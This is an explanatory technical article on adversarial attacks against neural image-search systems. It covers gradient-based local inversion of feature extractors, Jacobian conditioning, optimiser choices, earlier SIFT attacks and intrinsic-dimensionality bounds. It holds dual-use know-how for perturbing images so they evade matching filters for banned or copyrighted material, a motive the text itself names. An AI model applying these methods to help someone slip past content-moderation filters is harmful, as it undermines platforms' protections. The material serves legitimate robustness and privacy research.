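# Adversarial image retrieval by local inversion of deep feature extractors

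## How image search compares pictures, and how a query can mislead it

Content-based image retrieval finds the pictures in a collection that resemble a query picture. Reverse image search on the web does this, as do filters that compare uploads with banned or copyrighted material and place-recognition software that estimates where a robot's camera is. Most such systems now use a neural network, called the feature extractor, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called its feature vector. The system treats two pictures as similar when their vectors are close together.

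Pictures that look alike to people can have feature vectors that are far apart. Someone who knows the network can change a picture's pixels slightly, leaving it looking much the same, and still move its feature vector a long way. If the vector lands near that of a second picture, the search returns the second picture's neighbours. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, altered a photograph of a flower in this way and got back the results for a tower. The method amounts to a local inversion of the extractor, because it searches close to an original image for a picture whose feature vector approximates a chosen one. Its usefulness depends on how close the vector can get to the chosen one before the picture stops looking like the original.

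### From a photograph to a ranked list

When a user submits a photograph, the system first resizes it so that the longer side has a fixed number of pixels. *ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with about 100 million stored images, used 384, 512 or 724 pixels depending on the network.

The resized picture then goes through the network. A convolutional network slides small learned filters over the image, layer after layer, and produces a coarse grid with one number per channel (roughly, per final filter) at each position. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and computes a description of each patch using information from all of them. Both kinds are in use, and Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues tested 23 convolutional networks and 45 transformers.

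Pooling collapses the grid into a single list. Max pooling keeps each channel's largest response, and sum pooling adds each channel's responses. Generalised-mean pooling raises the responses to a power *p*, averages them and takes the *p*-th root, which gives the ordinary mean at *p* = 1 and approaches the maximum as *p* grows. All three discard the position of each response, so two pictures with different layouts can pool to the same list. Some systems then whiten the result by subtracting the average vector of a training collection and applying a linear map that removes correlations between the components and evens out their spread. Finally, the system divides the vector by its length, so that every picture lies on a sphere of radius 1.

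The stored pictures have gone through the same steps in advance. To compare the query with one of them, the system multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the products. For vectors of length 1 this inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them, hence the name cosine similarity: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle. It also fixes the straight-line distance, since

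$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\,a^\top b ,$$

so ranking by largest inner product and ranking by smallest distance give the same order.

An invented collection of three pictures shows how vectors determine search ranks. Each vector here has two numbers instead of the usual hundreds or thousands. The query is a new photograph of a flower, with vector (0.28, 0.96). An attacker alters its pixels until the vector becomes (0.96, 0.28).

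| Stored picture | Feature vector | Inner product with the original query | Inner product with the altered query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | (0, 1) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Bridge | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Tower | (1, 0) | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The original query returns pictures of a flower, a bridge and a tower, in that order. Altering the query reverses the order, although the collection and the network are unchanged.

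Researchers usually score a ranking by its average precision. Precision at a given rank is the share of results so far that are relevant. Avrithis's lecture slides, *image retrieval and manifold learning*, give an example of twelve results in which the six relevant ones are at ranks 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10. Precision is 1.00 at ranks 1 and 2, 0.75 at rank 4, and 0.57 at rank 7. The average over all six relevant ranks is about 0.75, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The mean of this score over many queries is the mean average precision, or mAP. A non-targeted attack is more successful the more it lowers mAP, whereas a concealed query is meant to score as close as possible to what the hidden picture would have scored.

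The score also depends heavily on the test. On ILIAS, the best network reached 31.3%, while standard models ten years older reached 1.3%. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues got their best results by re-ranking the first candidates with local descriptors, which describe small regions of a picture. In such a system, a query that imitates only the global vector determines which candidates are re-ranked, but not necessarily their final order.

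### Changing the pixels instead of the weights

A loss is a number that measures how far a result is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss lists, for each adjustable quantity, the rate at which the loss changes as that quantity increases. To lower the loss, one moves each quantity a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its rate. The back-propagation algorithm computes these rates for a network, starting at the output and working back layer by layer.

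In a toy network with one pixel and two layers, the pixel has the value 0.5, the first layer doubles it to 1, and the second triples that to 3. The target output is 2.4 and the loss is the squared error, 0.36. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 2.4) = 1.2 per unit of output. The second layer triples any change in its input, so the rate is 3.6 per unit of the first layer's output. The first layer doubles any change in the pixel, so the rate is 7.2 per unit of pixel value. Lowering the pixel by a hundredth of that, to 0.428, brings the output to 2.568 and the loss down to about 0.03.

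The same backward sweep also gives a rate for each of the network's two weights, 1.8 for the first multiplier and 1.2 for the second. Engineers use these rates to adjust the weights during training. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the pixel's rate, 7.2, to adjust the pixel.

A colour image of 322 by 322 pixels contains 311,052 values, so an attacker testing them one at a time would have to run a real extractor that many times. Back-propagation computes all the rates together, with about as much computation as a few runs. Tolias and colleagues start from the unaltered image and take many such steps, clipping the pixel values to the permitted range after each one.

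### What an attacker may want

The attacker alters a carrier image, and the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original is called the perturbation. A non-targeted attack moves the carrier's vector away from its original position in any direction. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2019) does this by maximising the distance between the old and new vectors while capping the change to any one pixel. A targeted attack moves the carrier's vector to a chosen target vector, usually that of a particular target image.

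A stored picture's rank depends on its distance from the query, so an attacker can change the rank by altering either one. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2022) analyses both cases, with the altered point moving nearer or farther. Altering a query spoils only that search, but an altered stored picture can appear in every user's results. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes an attack of the second kind, in which someone with write access to the index plants an item meant to be returned for as many ordinary queries as possible.

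People have had both protective and harmful reasons for doing this. Tolias and colleagues wanted to keep the query private, and they cite a Google help page stating that the company might store uploaded search pictures for seven days. A user might also want to keep a sensitive or copyrighted photograph from the search engine while checking whether anyone has published it. Liu and colleagues mention "cybercasing", in which burglars search online pictures for people who own valuables and are away on holiday. Owners who alter such pictures before posting them make them harder to match.

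On the harmful side, Furon notes that social networks compare uploads with collections of forbidden or copyrighted material, and an uploader may want to avoid detection. *Challenging the Security of CBIR Systems* (2010), where CBIR stands for content-based image retrieval, had already raised that concern about piracy filters. It is less clear whether anyone attempts this outside a laboratory. The engineer Gwenaël Doërr, then at the media technology company Technicolor, ended his slides *Content Fingerprinting and Security* by asking whether the subject was relevant in practice or an academic mind game.

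How visible the perturbation can be depends on the motive. A pirated image has to remain pleasant to look at, so its perturbation must be small, but a concealed query can be visibly noisy as long as it shows no trace of the hidden target. Tolias and colleagues found "does not look like the target" hard to express as a formula, so they required the result to look like the carrier instead.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Full knowledge, or white-box access, means having the extractor's weights and knowing every processing step around it, including the image size, the pooling and the whitening. An attacker who lacks the weights can optimise the picture on another network and hope that the effect carries over to the real one, which is called transfer. Some attacks fall between these two, such as that of Tolias and colleagues, who assume access to the network but ignore the whitening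 while they optimise.

### Attacks on hand-made descriptors

Researchers were misleading image search before it ran on neural networks. The usual descriptor then was SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe published in 2004. SIFT subtracts one blurred version of the picture from another to find keypoints, small spots that stand out from their surroundings. It gives each keypoint an orientation and summarises the brightness changes around it in 128 numbers. A picture has about a thousand keypoints, and the search system looks for stored pictures that share many of them.

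In 2009 Hsu, Lu and Pei proposed hiding a picture by erasing its keypoints. Their patch makes the brightest spot equal to the second brightest nearby, so the detector no longer finds a peak. Do, Kijak and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT*, repeated the attack against a search system holding 100,000 pictures from Flickr. They attacked 1,000 of the pictures at seven strengths, and the system still found the original every time. At the highest strength the attack deleted 871 of an average 1,034 keypoints, but it also accidentally created 605 new ones, close enough to the old ones that their descriptors still matched.

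The same group, Do, Kijak, Furon and Amsaleg, also built attacks that worked. *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems* (2010) removes some keypoints and forges others, and reports that this concealed pictures from a system of the same size. *Enlarging hacker's toolbox* (2012) leaves the keypoints in place but changes their orientation, using patches learned with a support vector machine, a simple trainable classifier. According to Doërr, a quarter turn did the most damage. In *Security-Oriented Picture-In-Picture Visual Modifications* (2012), the group designed distortions around inserted pictures. Doërr describes the device as a small patch, dense with keypoints, that pulls the search towards an intended item, which would now be called a targeted attack.

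Each of these attacks exploited a hand-written rule for how the detector picks a peak or assigns an orientation, so none needed a gradient through a network. A learned extractor has millions of weights and no such rule to exploit, so attackers use back-propagation instead.

### Distances without class boundaries

By 2019 there was a large literature on fooling image classifiers, but its methods do not carry over directly to search. A classifier scores an image against a fixed list of classes, so an attacker can raise the score for "flower" and lower the score for "tower" until the image crosses the boundary where the label changes. A search extractor outputs a position instead. Liu and colleagues point out that this leaves the attacker with no boundary to aim for and no obvious direction in which to change the pixels.

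The ranking changes at definite points that depend on which pictures are in the collection. In the three-picture example, the bridge overtakes the flower once the query has turned about 10 degrees towards the tower, and the tower comes first at 55 degrees. Without the bridge in the collection, the tower comes first at 29 degrees, even though the extractor is the same.

An attacker who has the stored vectors can rebuild a boundary from them. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) subtract the query's distance to the nearest wrong place from its distance to the nearest correct one, then follow the gradient that increases the difference. When the attacker had full knowledge and changed no colour value by more than 1/255 of its range, two current transformer-based models ranked the right place first for at most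 0.2% of queries on four benchmarks. The models failed almost completely, but this attack has an easier goal than a targeted one because any wrong place will do.

The other approach is to ignore the collection and aim for a target vector. *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (2026) optimises its queries to imitate the representation of a natural query, without using the candidates for retrieval. If the imitation were exact, both queries would produce the same ranking in any collection, including ones the attacker has never seen.

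In practice, some distance *ε* remains between the altered picture's vector and the target vector. If all vectors have length 1, each stored picture's score (its inner product with the query) is within *ε* of its score under the target. Two stored pictures therefore keep their order if their scores under the target differ by more than 2*ε*, but may swap if their scores are closer. The altered flower query lies 0.28 from the tower's vector. With this query, the tower scores only 0.02 higher than the bridge, compared with 0.20 higher for an exact copy of the tower's vector.

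## How back-propagation inverts the extractor near one image

To make a flower photograph return the same results as a tower photograph, an attacker has to solve a system of equations. The unknowns are the changes to the pixels, and each number in the tower's feature vector supplies one equation. The extractor that maps pixels to features is nonlinear, but a linear approximation describes it well close to any one image, and linear equations of this kind have a standard solution. Back-propagation instead gives a step in roughly the right direction, which takes much less computation. The attacker repeats this step, and the method works far better for some parts of the target vector than for others.

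### The smallest change that closes the gap

Let $x_c$ be the carrier image, written as a column of $n$ pixel values, and let $z_t$ be the target vector, with $d$ numbers. Changing one pixel slightly changes each feature at some rate. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of all these rates at $x_c$, with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. For a small perturbation $r$,

$$f(x_c + r) \approx f(x_c) + Jr .$$

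The attacker wants to close the gap $D = z_t - f(x_c)$, so the linear problem is to find an $r$ with $Jr = D$.

A photograph has far more pixel values than features, so many perturbations satisfy this equation. Any one of them splits into a weighted sum of the rows of $J$ and a remainder at right angles to every row. The remainder leaves all the features unchanged in the linear approximation, so it makes the perturbation longer and achieves nothing. The shortest solution therefore has no remainder and takes the form $r = J^\top a$ for some list $a$ of $d$ weights. Putting this into the equation gives $JJ^\top a = D$, and hence

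$$r^* = J^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} D .$$

The formula requires $JJ^\top$ to be invertible, which is true when no row of $J$ is a weighted sum of the others. "Shortest" refers to Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The singular values of $J$ determine how long this solution is. They belong to $d$ perpendicular directions in feature space. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the furthest that a pixel change of length 1 can move the features along direction $i$. If $D_i$ is the part of the gap along that direction, then

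$$\|r^*\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{D_i^2}{\sigma_i^2} ,$$

so a direction with half the singular value needs twice the pixel change. This is an estimate of the cost and not a lower bound, because the linear approximation may fail over the distance that $r^*$ covers. It also leaves out the limits on pixel values.

### Why nobody writes out the Jacobian

A colour image of 1024 by 768 pixels has 2,359,296 values. For an extractor with 2,048 features, $J$ has about 4.8 billion entries and takes up 19 gigabytes at four bytes each. Its entries also change with the pixels, so it holds for only one image.

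Back-propagation computes products with $J$ without building $J$. An extractor is a chain of layers, so its Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, $J = J_L \cdots J_2 J_1$. To obtain $J^\top v$, where $v$ holds one number per feature, the algorithm multiplies $v$ by the transpose of the last layer's Jacobian, multiplies the result by the transpose for the layer before, and continues back to the pixels. It carries only one vector at each stage. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same product as the gradient of $v^\top f(x)$ with respect to the pixels, with $v$ held fixed.

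According to *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018), computing $f(x)$ and $J^\top v$ together takes at most four times as many operations as computing $f(x)$ alone. It also takes more memory, because the intermediate values from the forward pass must be stored for the backward pass. Building the whole matrix $J$ takes one backward pass per feature, so 2,048 features require about as many passes as twenty attacks of 100 steps each.

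Software can also propagate changes forwards, from pixels to features, which gives $Jr$ for a chosen perturbation $r$. *Decomposing reverse-mode automatic differentiation* (Frostig, 2021) explains that computing the full Jacobian in either direction requires repeating the pass for every basis vector. Going forwards would take 2.36 million passes here.

Neither the forward nor the backward product gives the inverse in the formula for $r^*$. Pearlmutter and Siskind (2024), in *Automatic Differentiation*, showed how to multiply by an inverse Jacobian with about as much computation as multiplying by the Jacobian itself, but their method restricts the number of active variables in the program. An attacker could also solve $JJ^\top a = D$ by alternating backward and forward products. The solution would still hold only near the current image, so taking a rough step and computing a new gradient from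 there is usually simpler.

### The algorithm

The attacker minimises a loss that combines the remaining gap with the distortion:

$$L(x) = \tfrac12\|f(x) - z_t\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|x - x_c\|^2 .$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes changes to the pixels relative to the gap between $f(x)$ and $z_t$. The gradient of the loss is $J^\top(f(x) - z_t) + \lambda(x - x_c)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at the current image $x$. A backward pass starting from $v = f(x) - z_t$ computes the first term, and the second is a subtraction scaled by $\lambda$.

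1. Pass the target image through the extractor once and store its vector $z_t$. Set $x$ equal to the carrier $x_c$.
2. Run a forward pass to compute $f(x)$, keeping every layer's intermediate values.
3. Compute the loss from $f(x)$, $z_t$ and the distortion.
4. Run a backward pass from $f(x) - z_t$ to the pixels, and add $\lambda(x - x_c)$ to the result.
5. Move every pixel against its gradient, $x \leftarrow x - \eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
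6. Clip the picture: set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
7. Return to step 2 until the vector is close enough to the target or the permitted number of steps runs out.

Tolias and colleagues run 100 iterations when they match a single feature vector. If the loss does not converge, they divide the step size by five, double the number of iterations and start again.

With $\lambda = 0$, the first step is $r = \eta J^\top D$, which has the same form as $r^*$ except that the number $\eta$ replaces the matrix $(JJ^\top)^{-1}$. Repeating the step makes up for this difference. In the linear approximation, each step multiplies the gap along direction $i$ by $1 - \eta\sigma_i^2$. If $\eta$ is less than $2/\sigma_{\max}^2$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value, the gap shrinks in every direction that has a non-zero singular value. Every step is a weighted sum of the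 rows of $J$, so without clipping their sum converges to $r^*$.

A real extractor's Jacobian changes along the way, but part of this result still holds. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) proves that, for nonlinear least-squares problems with more unknowns than equations, gradient descent can take a nearly direct path to an optimal solution that is approximately the closest one to its starting point. The theorem is about network weights, not pixels, and it needs assumptions about the Jacobian throughout a neighbourhood of the start, which are hard to satisfy when some singular values are very small.

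### A target that is easy to approach and impossible to reach

Consider an invented extractor with two features and a picture with three pixels, where

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = (0.2,\ 0.2) .$$

The strong feature rises by 2 per unit of the first pixel, and the weak feature rises by 0.1 per unit of the second. The third pixel affects neither. Both features have to rise by 0.2.

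The exact solution is $r^* = (0.1, 2, 0)$, since 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 and 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no pixel can change by 2 and no valid image reaches this target.

One gradient step of size 0.25 gives $r = 0.25\,J^\top D = (0.1, 0.005, 0)$. It closes the strong feature's gap and reduces the weak feature's gap from 0.2 to 0.1995. The squared distance to the target falls by about half, from 0.08 to 0.0398, and the distance itself falls by 29%. The perturbation has a length of 0.10, compared with 2.00 for the exact solution.

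Further steps achieve little. Each one multiplies the weak feature's gap by 1 − 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.9975, so closing 90% of it would take about 920 steps and change the second pixel by 1.8. A larger step size does not solve the problem, because above 0.5 the strong feature overshoots by more with each step. If the second pixel starts at 0.5, it reaches its limit of 1 after 115 steps. Clipping then holds it there, leaving a gap of 0.15 in the weak feature.

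Such a problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that its singular values differ so much that some small changes in the output require very large changes in the input. Here the singular values differ by a factor of 20, so the values of $\sigma_i^2$, which determine the speed of gradient descent, differ by a factor of 400.

Image networks can be far more uneven. *i-RevNet* (2018) examined a photograph classifier whose convolutional part has an exact inverse by construction. Its input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the Jacobian has 150,528 singular values. For one natural image, which the paper describes as typical, the largest 1,000 singular values accounted for 80% of the sum of all the squared singular values, and the largest 10,000 for 97%. The average squared singular value in the top 1,000 is therefore about 3,700 times that of the roughly 140,000 smallest. Moving the features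 a given distance along a typical weak direction would take about 60 times as much pixel change as moving them the same distance along a typical direction in the top 1,000.

A search extractor with 2,048 features has at most 2,048 non-zero singular values, so their spread may be quite different from that of the measured network. Still, the measurement shows that an inverse can exist and be very sensitive. The network's built-in inverse reconstructed photographs with a relative error of about three parts in a million, but inverting a blend of two pictures' vectors gave noisy results.

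A short move towards the target is enough for some purposes. *Active Image Indexing* (Fernandez, Douze and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same algorithm to help a platform recognise its own pictures. To save space, large search indexes often store a compressed code, which is a rounded version of the feature vector, instead of the full vector. Before a picture is published, the method alters its pixels to move its vector closer to the rounded version. An edited copy is then more likely to match the stored code.

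Ten iterations were enough for this, and they changed each colour value by roughly 2 levels out of 255 on average. Fernandez and colleagues report a 40% improvement in how often a search with an edited copy ranked the right original first, though they deliberately chose an index that degrades the vectors severely. The task is also easier than turning a flower's vector into a tower's, because the target is a rounded copy of the picture's own vector. Even so, the results varied more between pictures after the change than before. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that some features are easier to push than others.

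### A price on the perturbation or a cap

In the linear approximation, the loss with a penalty has its minimum at

$$r_\lambda = J^\top (JJ^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} D ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This closes a fraction $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2 + \lambda)$ of the gap along direction $i$. Where the squared singular value is much larger than $\lambda$, the gap closes almost completely, and where it is much smaller, the picture hardly changes. The penalty thus makes the attacker give up the expensive parts of the target first.

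A hard bound sets the maximum size of the perturbation in advance. If it limits the Euclidean length, the two forms are equivalent in the linear approximation, because each bound that prevents an exact solution corresponds to some value of $\lambda$. A cap on the change to each pixel has a different effect. In the three-pixel example, the common cap of 8/255 limits the first pixel's change to 0.031, although a change of 0.1 would close the strong feature's gap.

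| Method in the three-pixel example | Perturbation | Its length | Remaining distance to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.28 |
| No pixel changes by more than 8/255 | (0.031, 0.031, 0) | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One gradient step of size 0.25 | (0.1, 0.005, 0) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.09 | (0.098, 0.2, 0) | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Clipping only, second pixel starts at 0.5 | (0.1, 0.5, 0) | 0.51 | 0.15 |
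| Exact solution, outside the pixel range | (0.1, 2, 0) | 2.00 | 0 |

A per-pixel cap limits each pixel separately, so the attacker gains most by changing every useful pixel as much as the cap permits. Attacks under such a cap often use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. *Query Attack via Opposite-Direction Feature* (2018) takes repeated sign steps with clipping to push a query's vector towards its own negative. The attack is non-targeted in purpose, because it aims only to stop the query from retrieving its true matches, but the negated vector still gives the optimiser a definite point to approach.

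The penalty form needs more trial and error, because one can't tell from $\lambda$ how large the perturbation will be. Tolias and colleagues describe a common practice of trying several values and keeping the successful image with the least distortion. They also divide the distortion by the number of pixel values, so a $\lambda$ from their experiments has a different effect in a formula without that division.

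Some methods combine a distortion penalty with a bound on each pixel's change. Fernandez and colleagues, who use both, pass each pixel's adjustment through the hyperbolic tangent, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, and multiply the result by an estimate of how much change a viewer would notice there. The optimiser can then use any number as the adjustment while the actual change stays within the bound.

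The limits on pixel values apply whichever form the attacker chooses. An attacker can enforce them by clipping, by a change of variables, or with an optimiser that accepts limits directly. Saving the picture in an 8-bit file rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 1/255, which erases any change smaller than half that step.

### Gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS

Plain gradient descent uses one step size for all pixels, and the strongest direction limits that size. Adam, the optimiser that both Tolias and colleagues and Fernandez and colleagues use, adjusts the step for each pixel. It keeps a running average of the pixel's gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step this ratio is 1 or −1 for every pixel with a non-zero gradient, so these pixels all move by the full step size.

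With the step size of 0.01 that Tolias and colleagues used, Adam would move the second pixel in the example from 0.5 to its limit in a little over 50 steps, instead of 115. However, Adam can make the perturbation longer than necessary. For example, if a single feature responds to two pixels at rates of 2 and 0.1 and has to rise by 0.2, the shortest perturbation changes the pixels by 0.0998 and 0.0050. Adam changes both by 0.095, which makes the perturbation 35% longer.

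L-BFGS compares recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves, and takes longer steps where the curvature is low. For the feature loss, the curvature along direction $i$ is about $\sigma_i^2$. L-BFGS therefore recovers part of the inverse matrix that plain gradient descent leaves out. The variant L-BFGS-B also keeps each variable within set limits, which made it a natural choice for early attacks on classifiers.

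In practice, the gain from L-BFGS may be small. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) tried L-BFGS-B for reconstructing images from their features. They found no significant benefit over simpler gradient methods in preliminary experiments, although they agreed that it worked better for generating textures. A plausible explanation is that L-BFGS helps most in the weak directions, where pixel limits and penalties also leave the least room to move. Whichever optimiser they used, differentiating the network took nearly all the computing time.

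### What scaling to length 1 does to the gradient

Let $g(x)$ be the extractor's raw output before the system scales it to length 1, so that $f = g/\|g\|$. Half the squared gap is then $1 - f^\top z_t$, or one minus the cosine similarity. If $J_g$ is the Jacobian of the raw output, the chain rule gives the gradient of this loss as

$$-\frac{1}{\|g\|}\, J_g^\top \bigl(z_t - (f^\top z_t)\, f\bigr) .$$

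The bracket is the target vector minus its component along the current vector. Only the part at right angles to the current vector remains, because lengthening the raw output does not change the scaled output. For the flower query at (0.28, 0.96) and the tower at (1, 0), the bracket is (0.92, −0.27), which points along the circle towards the tower.

The factor $1/\|g\|$ appears because a change of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. The gradient still doesn't depend on the overall scale of the network's outputs, because making every raw output ten times as large would also make $J_g$ ten times as large, and the two factors would cancel. The length of the bracket is the sine of the angle between the two vectors, so the gradient shrinks toward zero as the picture's vector approaches the target. The gradient also vanishes when the target lies in exactly the opposite direction,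 so an attacker who aims a scaled vector at its own negative has to start with a small random change to the picture.

Scaling also breaks the formula for $r^*$. No small change of the pixels can move a scaled vector along its own direction, so one singular value is zero and $JJ^\top$ has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse solves this by inverting only the non-zero singular values. It leaves out the part of the gap along the current vector, which has a length of 0.72 for the flower and the tower. Later steps can still close this part, because the real vector turns on the sphere instead of following the straight line of the linear approximation. If it turns all the way to the target, the whole gap closes. The algorithm follows the curve by computing a new gradient after each step.

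### Starting from a photograph or from noise

The same optimisation can start from random noise. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) did this to find out how much information about a photograph survives in its features. They cite several earlier methods for inverting neural networks by back-propagation, including one that Ronald Williams published in 1986. To this approach they added a natural-image prior, a loss term that favours images with some of the regularities of photographs by discouraging extreme pixel values and large differences between neighbouring pixels. This term replaces the penalty on distance from a carrier.

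They inverted each of the 20 stages of a convolutional classifier for 100 photographs. They measured the error as the distance between the reconstruction's features and the original's, divided by the average distance between the features of different photographs. At the last stage, which outputs 1,000 numbers, the average error was 5.3% with the weakest prior and 8.5% with a prior 100 times as strong. They preferred the stronger prior for the late stages because it gave pictures that people could interpret.

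A reconstruction could match the features closely and still differ from the original photograph. Reconstructions from the early stages looked like slightly altered photographs, but those from the late stages contained similar parts in new arrangements. One reconstruction of a flamingo showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the prior considerably, the features still matched very well, but the pictures barely resembled anything natural.

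Many different pictures can thus have almost the same feature vector. Designers want this to some extent, since a search system should recognise a tower in different light or from a slightly different angle. It also follows from the dimensions in the linear approximation, because with 2,359,296 pixel values and 2,048 features, there are at least 2,357,248 independent ways to change the picture that leave the features unchanged.

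It is hard to tell from a network's design how much information about its input it discards. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) tried to reconstruct inputs from the features of standard residual networks, which add each block's input to its output. This worked for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but failed for those trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

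When many pictures fit the target vector, the starting image largely determines which one the algorithm finds. Each plain gradient step is a weighted sum of the rows of $J$, so in the linear approximation it cannot change anything in the picture that doesn't affect the features. In the three-pixel example, the third pixel keeps its starting value no matter how many steps are taken. A starting image of a flower therefore keeps most of its appearance, while a noise image stays noisy unless a prior smooths it. Mahendran and Vedaldi expected different noise starts to give different reconstructions, both for this reason and because gradient descent only searches locally.

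*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) avoids the search by training a second network to turn feature vectors back into images. Once trained, the network takes about 5 milliseconds per image. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that such a network may produce an average of the possible images. It also receives no carrier as input, so an attacker cannot use it to find an image that has the tower's feature vector and is close to a particular picture of a flower.

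Tolias and colleagues saw the effect of the starting point when they set $\lambda$ to zero. This removed the loss term that kept the image near the carrier, so the target image itself would have been a perfect solution. Because they started from the carrier, the optimisation still ended at images much closer to the carrier than to the target, without a worse match to the target's features.

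## What mathematics says about the smallest change needed

The smallest pixel change that alters a search result depends on how far the feature vector has to move and how much the pixels must change to move it that far. The statistics of distances between vectors give a fairly precise estimate of the first, at least for pictures that are already near neighbours. For the second, mathematics gives only a lower bound. The change actually needed can be many times larger, and sometimes no picture has the required vector.

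### How quickly neighbours accumulate

Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In $m$ dimensions the factor is $2^m$, so two radii and their volumes are enough to calculate $m$. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies this calculation to the stored vectors around one point, using the number of vectors within each radius in place of the volume.

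Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn stored vector lies within distance $r$ of the point. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use a definition by their co-author Michael Houle, in which the LID at distance $r$ is

$$\lim_{h\to 0^+}\frac{\ln F((1+h)r)-\ln F(r)}{\ln(1+h)} = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)} .$$

The LID of the point itself, written $\ell$ below, is the limit of this quantity as $r$ shrinks to zero. Very close to the point, $F(r)$ grows roughly as $r^\ell$.

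Finding twice as many neighbours means looking 41% farther out when the LID is 2, 15% farther when it is 5, and only 2.3% farther when it is 30. At an LID of 30, the hundredth neighbour is therefore only slightly farther away than the first, and a small movement can change their order.

The LID can be much smaller than the number of components in the vectors. If the neighbours have a Gaussian distribution on a flat ten-dimensional slice through the point, the LID is 10, whether the vectors have 100 components or 2,048.

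Nobody knows $F$ for a real collection, so researchers estimate $\ell$ from the distances $d_1, \dots, d_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours. The usual formula is the Hill estimator, which Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues derive as the value of $\ell$ that makes the observed distances most probable:

$$\hat\ell = -\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{d_i}{d_k}\right)^{-1} .$$

Suppose the five nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.80, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97 and 1.00. Their logarithms average −0.091, so the estimate is 11. Five distances are far too few in practice, because the standard error is about $\ell/\sqrt{k}$, or 5 here. Even with 100 distances and an estimate of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 to 37.

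### Whose list of neighbours changes

An attacker may move one vector towards another for any of three reasons. Moving a stored picture towards a query can raise the picture in that query's list. Moving a query towards a target can raise the query's rank among the target's neighbours, or it can raise the target's rank in the query's own list, which is what a concealed search needs. In *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020) call the ranking of the query around the target "target-centric" and the ranking in the query's own list "query-centric".

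These two rankings can disagree. Suppose the target is at 0 on a line, another stored picture is at 1 and the altered query is at 0.9. The query is the target's nearest neighbour, since it is 0.9 away and the other picture is 1 away. But when the stored pictures are ranked by distance from the query, the other picture comes first at 0.1 and the target comes second at 0.9.

If the query lies closer to the target than half the distance from the target to its nearest stored neighbour, the triangle inequality guarantees that every other stored picture is farther from the query, so the target ranks first. Meeting this condition requires moving the query much farther than the statistical results below suggest.

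Those results are simplest when distances are ranked from a fixed point. Moving a stored picture towards a fixed query changes only that picture's distance from the query, whereas moving the query changes its distance to every stored picture and may bring it closer to unintended ones along the way.

### Moving a query towards its hundredth neighbour

The harder case, in which the query's own list changes, is the subject of a theorem by Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They treat the stored vectors as a random sample of $n$ points. A location is the query's $k$-th neighbour "by expectation" if an average sample has $k$ points within that distance of the query. The query then moves in a straight line towards the location and covers a fraction $\delta$ of the distance. For a large enough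 sample, the location becomes the query's first neighbour by expectation if

$$1-(2k)^{-2/\ell} < \delta < \tfrac12 .$$

For the hundredth neighbour and an LID of 30, the threshold is about 0.30.

The proof compares three balls. The first is centered on the query's old position and the second on the target. Each is just large enough to contain half a stored point on average, so together they contain at most one on average. The third is centered on the query's new position and just reaches the target. If $\delta$ is above the threshold, this ball fits inside the union of the other two, so it also contains at most one stored point on average.

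The threshold follows from the sizes of the first two balls. A ball that reaches from the old query to the target contains $k$ points on average, and a ball that contains half a point on average has a radius $(2k)^{-1/\ell}$ times as large. The exponent in the theorem is twice as large because the geometry uses squared distances. The argument also assumes that the LID changes smoothly, so that it is nearly the same around the query and the target.

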